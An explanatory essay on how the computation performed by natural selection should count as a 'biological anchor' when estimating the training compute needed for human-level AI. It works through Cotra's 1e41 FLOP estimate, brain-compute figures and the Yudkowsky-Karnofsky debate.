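# How evolution's search should count when estimating the compute needed for human-level AI

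## Background: computation in brains, training runs and natural selection

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that forecasters use as a first guess at how much computation an AI developer will need to train a very capable system. The reasoning is that some physical process produced human intelligence, and that process involved a finite amount of computation. Anyone who can estimate that amount can then ask when AI developers will be able to afford as much.

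The difficulty is choosing the process. A single human brain performs roughly 1e24 arithmetic operations (1 followed by 24 zeros) between birth and about age 32. *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), the draft report by Ajeya Cotra that gave the method its present form, estimates that all nervous systems since the first neurons have performed about 1e41, which is 1e17 times as many. AI developers passed the smaller number around 2022 and are still far from the larger, so forecasters who start from one lifetime will predict much earlier dates than those who start from evolution.

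### Counting operations

Computers do much of their arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which consist of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. "Compute" usually means the total number of operations a process performs.

FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine performs per second, while FLOP is the total number of operations a job takes. Multiplying the rate by the running time gives the total, so a machine that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds (about 32 years) performs 1e24 FLOP.

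An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two estimates three orders of magnitude apart differ by a factor of a thousand. Because these numbers are so uncertain, forecasters mostly work with the exponents and ignore the leading digits.

### Training a model

Most current AI models are neural networks. A network is a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and a large model has many billions of them.

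Training a neural network means finding good values for its parameters, and running it means using the trained network. Training takes far more compute because it involves running the network over and over. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about 5 million games against itself during training. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

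Developers find the values by gradient descent. The network makes a prediction, a formula scores how wrong it was, and calculus then gives, for every parameter at once, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error. The training program moves each parameter a little way in that direction and goes on to the next batch of data. In symbols, one step is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the error, ∇L for the gradient (the list of slopes, one per parameter) and η for the size of the step.

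Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) sets out two ways of estimating what all this costs when a developer has not published a figure. One starts from the hardware: number of chips, times seconds of training, times FLOP/s per chip, times the share of that speed the chips really achieve. The other starts from the model. For a standard network that uses all its parameters on every input,

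C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the network processes. Of the six operations per parameter, about two go into making the prediction and four into working out the gradient. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens would take about 6e23 FLOP.

As of late 2026, the largest known training run is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 1e27 FLOP. This figure comes from *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article, and is based on estimates by the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI described the run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The chip count is consistent with the compute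 estimate, since 1e27 FLOP spread over 100,000 chips is 1e22 FLOP per chip, which would take about four months at a sustained 1e15 FLOP/s.

Bhatia gives 1.8e19 FLOP for GPT-1 in 2018 and 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020. Before the Astra estimate, the largest run Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4's, at about 5e26 FLOP.

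The Astra number is the highest among training runs that outsiders can estimate, but it is weak evidence of how much compute a good model needs. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 1e26 FLOP. The company's largest models may have used more.

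Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean the compute for the final run that produces the model, excluding the experiments that came before. Including those experiments can change which of two models ranks higher. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI probably used more compute on developing GPT-5 when experiments are counted. This matters when comparing a training run with evolution, because the evolutionary total includes all the failures.

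### What a brain computes

Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so researchers estimate how many of these operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. The standard reference is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts while working at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

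The method he leans on most starts from how neurons signal. A neuron receives signals from other neurons along its branches. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, and a brief electrical spike travels down its axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike can release chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down. Modellers often reduce the strength of that push to a single number, the synaptic weight, which does roughly the job that a parameter does in an artificial network. On this picture each arrival of a spike at a synapse is a small piece of arithmetic, and an estimate of the brain's computation is mostly a count of arrivals:

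FLOP/s ≈ synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per arrival

A human brain has very roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so about 1e13 to 1e15 spikes reach synapses each second. If modeling each spike's arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP, modeling the whole brain takes 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith finds that range plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 1e21. He uses other approaches mainly as checks. One starts with a brain region that artificial systems already imitate, such as the retina or part of the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. He gives it less weight because the visual cortex's full function is unclear and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. Another derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use and Landauer's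 principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. He also briefly considers how fast the brain moves information around.

The phrase "brain FLOP/s" remains contentious. Estimates describe the speed that would suffice to copy the brain's way of working at a certain level of detail, and a cleverer method might need much less, so no single number is the equivalent of a brain. Speed is also only one resource among several, and a computer with enough FLOP/s but too little memory would not match a brain. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the memory to hold all the synaptic weights, about 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

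The sum leaves out some of the brain's biology. Neurons also release chemicals that spread through whole regions, some connect directly through electrical junctions, and non-neuronal cells may take part in processing too. Experts disagree about how much of this matters, and Carlsmith noticed that they tend to differ over where the burden of proof lies. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for strong reasons to add detail, while others start with the cell's full complexity and ask for strong reasons to leave any of it out, and current evidence isn't enough to satisfy either group.

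The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how thin that evidence is. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried an easier case, applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor whose every part they could observe and alter. The methods did not reveal how the chip processes information. Both results are reasons to distrust anyone who is sure of the order of magnitude of the brain's computing power. Neither is much reason to think that brains need enormous computing power, since processing speed is hardly the obstacle to simulating 302 neurons. Carlsmith adds that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures.

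So 1e15 FLOP/s is a central guess within a range of four orders of magnitude, and the true value could lie outside that range. Any error in this guess changes the lifetime total by the same factor, so a brain that needs a hundred times the FLOP/s has done a hundred times the computation by age 32. This uncertainty is serious, but it is small compared with the 17 orders of magnitude between the computation in a lifetime and in all of evolution.

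### From the speed of a brain to the cost of making one

The first forecasters to use figures like these compared rates of computation. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each estimated how fast the brain runs and extrapolated the trend in computer hardware to find when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted the late 2020s.

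Those last two forecasts have held up well. In September 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, Axios reported. Moravec's record is still a reason to be cautious about the method, because he shifted his date by thirty years within eleven years while using the same kind of comparison.

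Comparing rates of computation also leaves out software, and this was plain by 2020. A single V100 graphics chip then delivered about 1e14 FLOP/s for around $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku delivered about 4e17 for around $1 billion. Those two speeds span most of the range that Carlsmith considers plausible for the brain. If his range is right, the hardware to run a mind already existed, but there was no human-level software to run on it. Moravec and Kurzweil had both anticipated this objection. Moravec replied that computer power determined the pace of AI progress, so software would follow, and Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to the problem.

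Machine learning offers a way to quantify how hard the software is to get. If training turns computation and data into software, then the amount of training compute measures that difficulty, at least partly. Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, built her report on that idea. She asked in which year a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To estimate the compute required, she treated the human brain as a proof of concept and asked how much computation had gone into training it.

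The amount of computation it took to train the human brain depends on how long the training lasted and how much computation took place at each moment, as Epoch AI explained in a 2022 summary of Cotra's report. If training begins at birth, the total is the brain's rate of computation multiplied by about 32 years. But a newborn's brain already has its regions laid out and its rules for learning in place. If the computation that produced this structure also counts, the total must include the infant's ancestors, back to the first animals with neurons. Cotra kept both answers as anchors and added four more that lie between them, which she derived from the size of the brain and of the genome.

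### Natural selection as a search

To put evolution on the same scale as a training run, a forecaster has to treat it as a search for good designs. Epoch AI describes the evolution anchor as a very big search through possible neural architectures and environments that eventually stumbled on the human brain. The word "search" needs care because natural selection has no target, and intelligence spreads only where it happens to help. The comparison is possible because selection, like training, improves designs by trial and error.

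Natural selection requires only variation, differences in reproduction, and inheritance. Offspring differ from their parents because DNA copying introduces errors and sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents. In a given environment, some of these offspring leave more surviving young than others, a difference biologists call fitness. Young animals inherit their parents' genes, so the versions that helped become more common in the next generation, where new variation arises on top of them.

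A textbook calculation shows how slowly this can go. Suppose that one version of a gene gives its carriers 1 percent more surviving young, and that a share p of a large population carries it. Leaving aside chance and the complications of sex, the share in the next generation is

p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp), with s = 0.01

which amounts to multiplying the odds of carrying the gene, p/(1 − p), by 1.01 each time. To go from one animal in a thousand to all but one in a thousand takes about 1,400 generations. Most helpful mutations never get so far, because accident removes them while they are still rare. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out in 1927 that a new mutation with a 1 percent advantage has only about one chance in fifty of spreading. Meanwhile every animal in the population, carrier or not, lives out its life with its nervous system running, and it is this activity, over the whole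 of animal history, that the evolution anchor adds up.

Gradient descent gets far more guidance from each trial than natural selection does. With about three times the computation needed for a single prediction, it finds a direction of improvement for every parameter in the network. Selection gets only a number of surviving young from an animal's whole life, with no indication of which genes were responsible, and mutations arise whether or not they would be useful. But selection can change things that gradient descent normally leaves alone, including how many neurons there are, how they connect, what rules they learn by, and what the animal finds rewarding. In AI development, human researchers make most of the corresponding choices before the training run begins.

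Natural selection acts on genomes, which guide how brains are built. Each brain then learns from experience by changing its synapses, and those changes do not enter the genes the animal passes on. A training run partly resembles both selection and lifetime learning. Like a brain during its lifetime, a single network changes in response to data, but it usually starts from random parameters, without what a newborn inherits.

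## Deciding what evolution is evidence of, and what to compare it with

Forecasters use evolution in four ways: as proof that human-level intelligence is possible, as evidence of how hard it is to find, as an amount of computation that engineers will have to repeat, or as a soft upper bound on the computation they will need. Much of the dispute over the evolution anchor is between people who have different uses in mind.

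Evolution requires the fewest assumptions when used only as proof that human-level intelligence is possible. If physical processes produced the human brain, then a physical system can have human-level intelligence. Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects managed long before people did. But little else follows from a proof of possibility. People had watched birds for thousands of years, but nobody could have worked out from birds alone when aircraft would arrive or what they would cost.

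The second use of evolution is as evidence of how rare good designs are among all possible designs. A process with no foresight reached the human brain through small improvements, so perhaps such designs are common enough for engineers to find one too. That is a reason to think human-level AI is not extremely difficult to build, but it isn't enough to estimate how many operations building it would take or in what year it will happen.

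If training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, which is a generous assumption, developers would take 20 years, until around 2046, to get from today's 1e27 FLOP to evolution's 1e41. So anyone who thinks developers must use as much compute as evolution did should rule out human-level AI before the mid-2040s. But that conclusion depends on the very strong premise that no method needs much less compute than evolution's.

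Treating evolution as an upper bound gives nearly the opposite forecast from the same arithmetic. If repeating evolution is one way to get human-level intelligence, and developers can use any method that needs less computation, they will probably have human-level AI by the time they can afford 1e41 FLOP, and possibly long before. If a student could one day buy that much computation for $1,000, it would be odd to expect human-level AI to still be centuries away. The bound could be too low, because a rerun might need luck that Earth happened to have, or because simulating the environment might take more computation than simulating the brains in it.

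### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave a short version of the case from evolution. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. In paraphrase:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution managed that, people can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents people from using their ability to build it.

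The argument for the second premise is that evolution had no intelligence or forethought. People have both, so they should in principle be able to get the same result much faster.

Chalmers says one could resist the argument by holding that evolution had supernatural help, that it relied on processes no machine can reproduce, that its history was too complex to duplicate, or that it needed an enormous amount of luck. To make the disagreement clearer, he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but anyone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck now has to reject the first.

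His conclusion is much weaker than a forecast. He stipulates that "before long" means within centuries, and he leaves open whether AI will come from brain emulation, artificial evolution or machine learning, though he doubts that anyone will write the program by hand. He also thought software was the main bottleneck, so extrapolating hardware trends was a poor way to predict dates. He guessed that human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. Sixteen years later, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he believed his company had built it. Even if Brockman is right, the argument was sound within its limits, because it gave no timing more precise than "centuries".

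### Two ways to argue from evolution to engineering

Chalmers's second premise goes directly from what evolution did to what engineers can do. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2012) split this step into two separate arguments.

They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
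3. If it is non-hard for evolution, building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

In the "non-hard" scenario, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the contrasting scenario, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life does. The first premise doesn't favor either scenario, because in both, people would find themselves on a planet where human-level intelligence evolved. The second premise therefore needs its own evidence.

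The third premise, that engineers can soon solve a problem that evolution could solve, has a different weakness. Shulman and Bostrom point out that support for it has to come from outside the argument, from some reason to be optimistic about AI researchers. A forecaster who is optimistic enough about researchers no longer needs the evidence from evolution, because researchers that good might solve problems that evolution never could.

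The outside support was weak in 2012 but is much stronger now. AI developers have used training runs of about 1e27 FLOP or less to build systems that at least one developer considers generally intelligent. This is direct evidence about what engineers can do, and it now provides most of the support that the third premise used to provide.

The other argument, which Shulman and Bostrom call the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps the first two premises and replaces the rest with a claim about computers. A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection by scoring a population of candidate designs, keeping the better ones, and making altered copies of them for the next round. If computers will soon be fast enough to repeat all of natural selection's relevant work within a human timescale, genetic algorithms running on them should produce comparable results, including human-level intelligence.

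The argument's advantage is that it doesn't depend on researchers being clever, only on fast computers and a method that has already worked once. But they concluded from a rough count of the world's neurons that even a century of Moore's law (the exponential growth in computing power) would not provide enough computation for a straightforward rerun of evolution. The argument therefore depends on how much computation a smarter search could save, and they found no basis for estimating that. They doubted that the savings would be large enough, which left them with the argument from problem difficulty.

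The two arguments correspond to two of the four uses. Evolution serves as evidence of how hard the search is in the problem-difficulty argument, and as an upper bound in the genetic-algorithm version. Neither argument implies that engineers must use as much compute as evolution did. If rerunning evolution will take more compute than anyone can obtain for a century, nobody will get AI that way this century, but they might still get it by other methods. Developers who used gradient descent, one of those other methods, never needed the fast computers that the genetic-algorithm argument called for.

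Both arguments fail if human intelligence was hard for evolution in the sense above. An engineer would then have to simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets to be confident of one success, so 1e41 FLOP would no longer be an upper bound on the compute needed.

### Matching the boundaries

A forecaster who compares evolution's compute with the compute used to develop AI should count failed trials on both sides or neither. Evolution's total includes failures, so it shouldn't be compared with only the final training run of a large model, which is the attempt that worked.

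In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a reader called adamShimi made the related point that evolution's total compute is an upper bound on the whole human process of searching for AI. That process includes experiments, the thinking of the people who plan them, and the accumulated knowledge that both rely on.

Experiments are the easiest of these to measure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. It started from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI's accounts spread the research spending over several years, so Epoch AI doubled that figure, assuming that "several" meant two. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for OpenAI's released models. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which it estimated used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three to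 five and a half months, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

The final runs cost about a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The estimate is rough because the press reports drew on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used share-sale documents from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, to find how much of their R&D compute spending went to final runs. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's share might be higher because followers can learn from the leaders' experiments and so run fewer of their own, but Z.ai is also a follower and its share is close to OpenAI's.

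These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, with jobs failing and machines sitting idle between them. Counting experiments therefore multiplies the compute on the AI side of the comparison by roughly four to ten, or perhaps a little less. The total can also grow while the final run shrinks, as probably happened with GPT-5. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion.

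Evolution's total covers all lineages, so the AI total should also cover more than one company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five leading developers that add up to the equivalent of about 6 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At 1e15 FLOP/s each, they could perform 2e29 operations in a year of nonstop use. Chips achieve perhaps a quarter of their top speed, and OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. If the others are similar, a year of R&D on that hardware comes to about 2e28 FLOP. Earlier years add little, since OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

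The researchers' own thinking can go on the same scale. Suppose that 10,000 people have worked on the problem for 20 years, with brains that run at 1e15 FLOP/s. Twenty years is about 6.3e8 seconds, so

10,000 × 6.3e8 × 1e15 ≈ 6e27 FLOP

This counts the hours they spend sleeping and eating. But evolution's total also includes sleeping animals, so it is more consistent to keep those hours in. Using either end of Carlsmith's range for the brain would raise or lower the result by two orders of magnitude.

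Human culture is the largest item by far. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and that text contains the results of a long search, including arithmetic, grammar, law, chemistry and programming. Roughly 1e11 people have ever been born. At 1e24 FLOP per life, their brains have performed about 1e35 operations in total.

| What the estimate counts | Rough total in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Largest known final training run | 1e27 |
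| 10,000 researchers thinking for 20 years | 6e27 |
| One year of R&D at five leading developers, on end-2025 hardware | 2e28 |
| All human lives so far, at 1e24 each | 1e35 |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 |

Counting experiments and researchers narrows the gap between AI and evolution only a little, from 14 orders of magnitude to about 12 or 13. Also counting culture narrows it to six. The size of the gap therefore depends mostly on whether culture counts, and the figure for culture is the least certain in the table.

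A forecaster who counts only the useful part of human thought ought to count only the useful part of animal history as well. Many of those 1e11 people died as children, almost none of them wrote anything that survives, and most of what their brains did, such as seeing and walking, added nothing to the world's libraries. These facts support a lower figure, but nearly the same discount applies to evolution, because most of the computation in nervous systems kept animals alive from day to day and very little of it tested an improvement in intelligence.

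Matching can also go too far. Evolution produced the brains of the researchers and of everyone who wrote the training text. If an AI system's compute total includes everything that led to the system, it includes all of evolution, and the comparison is no longer informative.

Where to stop counting depends on the question. A comparison of how efficiently engineers and natural selection search should include experiments, researchers and at least some of culture, because all of them helped with the search. An estimate of when developers can afford human-level AI should count only what they still have to buy, which excludes the text's 1e35 FLOP because the text already exists. That estimate should also subtract from evolution's total the compute evolution used to discover whatever developers can now get from text. The size of this deduction depends on how much of evolution's search can be replaced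 by training on text.

### Whether the two totals are comparable at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this whole exercise is a mistake. His 2021 essay consists of imagined conversations with people who forecast AI from biology. In one, set in about 2006, a forecaster adds up the computation in all brains before modern humans, gets roughly 1e43 operations, and concludes that human-level AI is a long way off.

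Yudkowsky replies with a comparison to energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy so differently that the brain's figure is no use for estimating the machine's. He argues that they use computation just as differently. In his view, the computation forecast sounds more respectable than the energy forecast only because people know how brains and chips consume power but don't know how brains use computation, or how the first human-level AI will.

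In his view the arrival date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph only the first of these, and biology provides only one data point, from a process that involved no knowledge of how to build minds.

The researchers' row in the table supports him. The 6e27 operations of human thought are fewer than the leading developers' chips can perform in a year of R&D, but that thought produced the network designs and training methods that the chips' work depended on. An operation in a researcher's brain and one in an ant's contribute very different amounts to the search, and there is no known way to convert between them. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats 1e41 operations as the compute needed for human-level AI.

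This is less of a problem for someone who treats 1e41 as an upper bound, which was the basis of the reply by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Cotra's report estimates when one expensive route to AI becomes affordable, and argues that by then somebody will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. As Karnofsky pointed out, it does not assume that developers will build AI the way evolution did, or even with the machine learning methods of 2020. A new method would bring the date forward. He thought it reasonable to reject 1e43 as a median estimate, but he couldn't see how the figure was irrelevant, since people can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

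He also answered the point about watts. He would have been interested in a forecast based on power if AI systems had reliably improved as they used more of it, if they had shown roughly insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like power levels, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation came much closer to meeting those conditions. The analogy therefore counts more against a measure chosen at random than against computation, which has a track record.

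Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument from an upper bound and replied that the compute-heavy route might not work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something not too different from such a network was a strong contender. The evidence so far favors Karnofsky's view, since the largest training run now uses about 50 times as much compute as GPT-4's and models have kept getting better. But developers have also changed their methods, so this isn't a clean test of the exact design Yudkowsky had in mind.

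That answer is aimed at Cotra's estimates for brain-sized neural networks. It has much less force against the evolution anchor, because evolution's method is known to have worked at least once. However, the evolution anchor gives a far larger compute estimate.

Yudkowsky's position also contains a tension, which he noticed himself. He calls the evolutionary total uninformative, but he also says that anyone could have seen in 2006 that it was too high, because rerunning evolution would take an extremely large amount of compute and its main attraction was that it required no idea of how to design a mind. His opponents in the dialogue object that a number can't be both useless and a predictable overestimate. He grants that there is "some justice to that" and separates the two claims. But a predictable overestimate is more or less what Karnofsky means by a soft upper bound.

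He even suggests how people who insist on biology could do slightly better. They should picture the required computation falling over time from evolution's total towards that of a single brain, as knowledge replaces blind search. In 1960 a researcher with an unlimited computer might have needed the full 1e43 operations. He reckoned that gradient descent had since cut the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude. His example of a possible next step was mixture-of-experts, a technique in which only part of a network handles each input, though he said he didn't expect much from it. It later became common in large language models, which counts against his guess but supports his broader claim that people keep finding methods that need less compute.

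An upper bound also holds only if research keeps up with hardware. Shulman, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, argued that forecasters should focus mostly on compute because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, replied that a constant number of researchers still produces a steady stream of better algorithms, so slow growth in their number doesn't make their contribution small. She added that biological anchors work as upper bounds if researchers reliably find methods as good as biology's soon after the hardware for them exists. If they don't, developers could have 1e41 FLOP available and still lack the algorithms for human-level AI.

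Yudkowsky's objection succeeds against treating 1e41 as the compute that developers would have to use again, and against any forecast that has it as the central estimate, but the number is still relevant. As Karnofsky replied, it can serve as an upper bound. But a bound 14 orders of magnitude above the largest training run does little to narrow the range, because it is compatible with human-level AI this year or in 2045. Cotra also did not use her results purely as a bound. She thought that ignoring routes that need less compute made her probabilities too low, but she judged that other errors pushed the opposite way. She ended up reading her overall forecast as a rough central estimate, and to that extent Yudkowsky was criticising something she did.

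## Adding up the computation evolution performed

Cotra's figure of 1e41 FLOP comes from multiplying three rough guesses. Cotra (2020) says in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* that she spent less time thinking about this anchor than about any of her other five. The multiplication is short enough to check line by line. Others have reached different totals by counting neurons or measuring sunlight.

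### Cotra's sum

The formula is

total FLOP = seconds since the first neurons × animals alive at once × FLOP/s per animal

Cotra dated the first neurons to when animals split from other complex life, since almost all animals have neurons. She took the date of that split, about 600 million years ago, from an online database of such splits. A year has about 3.15e7 seconds, so 6e8 years is 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounded down to 1e16.

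For the other two inputs, she took as her typical animal the nematode, a large group of mostly tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*. Brian Tomasik's blog post *How Many Wild Animals Are There?* gives a range of 1e20 to 1e22 nematodes alive at any time, and she used the middle value, 1e21. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, or slightly more than one operation per synapse per second. This is consistent with her figure of 1e15 FLOP/s for people, since a human brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and would therefore perform one to ten operations per synapse per second.

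The result is

1e16 s × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

Without the rounding, the estimate would be 2e41. In the same passage, Cotra calls the period "~1 billion years", which would give 3e41. Neither change matters in an estimate this rough.

If 1e21 worms together perform 1e25 operations every second, they match GPT-4's training compute in about two seconds and GPT-6 Astra's in under two minutes. Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt make the GPT-4 comparison in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, written during a 2023 mentorship programme, and find totals this large hard to take seriously. But their objection is about how little an operation in a worm is worth, and the multiplication could be correct even if each operation is worth almost nothing.

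### Why the smallest animals count for so much

Small animals are so numerous that they more than make up for their tiny nervous systems. The most detailed count is *How many neurons are there?* (2018), a blog report that Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's technical advisors, had commissioned. It multiplies the population of each group by the number of neurons in a representative species:

| Animals | Neurons in one animal | Neurons alive today |
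|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 302 | 1.2e23 to 7.7e23 |
| Land arthropods | about 5,800 (springtail) to 1e5 (fruit fly) | 1e23 to 2e23 |
| Fish | about 5 million (small species) | 4e22 to 1.4e23 |
| Wild mammals | about 5e8 (rabbit) | 5e19 to 5e20 |
| Humans | 8.6e10 | 6e20 |

All the world's people together have less than one percent as many neurons as its nematodes. Yet by Cotra's figures, today's humans perform almost as much computation as the worms, because 7 billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each come to 7e24 FLOP/s, compared with 1e25 for the worms. Her estimate depends on synapses, and a human neuron has thousands of them while a worm's has about 25. She still chose the worm as the average ancestor because there were very few humans for most of the last 600 million years, while the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same.

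That reasoning works for humans but less well for fish, which have been common for hundreds of millions of years. If a fish neuron has 300 synapses, which is only a guess, then 1e23 fish neurons have 3e25 synapses. At one operation per synapse per second, they perform about three times as much computation as all the nematodes. Tiny animals therefore clearly dominate by headcount, but only roughly by number of neurons and possibly not by number of synapses. Including fish properly might raise the total severalfold.

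### Which input matters most

The three inputs are not equally uncertain.

| Input | Cotra's value | Plausible range | Spread in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of nervous systems | 6e8 | 4.7e8 to 1e9 | about 2 times |
| Animals alive at once | 1e21 | 1e20 to 1e22 | 100 times |
| FLOP/s per animal | 1e4 | 1e2 to 1e6 | 10,000 times |

The start date hardly affects the total. Even counting only from when insects appeared, about 470 million years ago, would lower it by less than a quarter.

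Biologists also have a better idea of the population than the range of 100 suggests. Nanyang Technological University (2019) described the first attempt at a global map of soil nematodes and reported about 57 billion for every human. With 7.7 billion people, that makes 4.4e20 in the soil alone. The sea floor has many more, so 1e21 is probably right to within a factor of a few. The population in the distant past is harder to know. Most of the nematodes in the 2018 neuron count live in soil, and there was little soil before plants spread onto land. But even if soil nematodes were missing for the first 130 million of the 600 million years, the total would fall by less than a fifth.

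The least certain input is how much computation each worm performs. Carlsmith's plausible range for the human brain extends two orders of magnitude either side of 1e15 FLOP/s, and applying the same uncertainty to the worm gives 1e2 to 1e6 FLOP/s. Even this range may be too narrow, because his method counts spikes, but most of the worm's neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages. He also knew of no working simulation of the worm to check the figure against.

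The total is about 1e38 with all three inputs at their lowest values and about 3e44 with all three at their highest. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so 1e39 to 1e43 is a more reasonable range. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it grows tenfold about every 1.4 years, so it would reach the top of this range about six years after the bottom.

### Counting neurons instead of animals

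Shulman and Bostrom had done a similar calculation eight years earlier. They counted the neurons that engineers would have to simulate, because artificial evolution usually uses most of its computation to test candidates, and testing a candidate for intelligence probably means letting its brain develop, learn and think. They had considered counting organisms instead, as a crude measure of how many designs evolution had tried. But bacteria and similar cells outnumber insects by about eleven orders of magnitude, and much of what evolution achieved in them was chemistry that engineers can skip because computers run on electricity.

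They gave all 1e19 of the world's insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, 1e5, which makes 1e24, and added a factor of ten for every other kind of animal. That gave 1e25 neurons. They were deliberately aiming high, and the 2018 count shows by how much. Most of those 1e19 "insects" are in fact springtails and mites with a few thousand neurons each, and the count's abstract puts the world total at 1e23 to 1e24. (One passage further down gives 1e24 to 3e24, so even the careful version isn't entirely consistent.)

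The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much of its biology the simulation includes:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron |
|---|---|
| Abstract model covering groups of neurons | 1 to 10 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, which models the electrical currents across the membrane | 1.2 million |
| Detailed model with many compartments per neuron | 1e9 to 1e10 |

Shulman and Bostrom then imagined replaying a billion years of evolution in one year. They concluded that this would require a computer that performs between 1e31 and 1e44 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS).

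The top of that range follows from their inputs, but the bottom does not. At one operation per second for each neuron, the cheapest replay needs

1e25 neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 1e9 = 1e34 FLOP/s

which is a thousand times the printed figure. They could have got 1e31 by subtracting the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice, though they don't show their working. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that a straightforward replay was far out of reach, since it made the task look easier than their own inputs imply.

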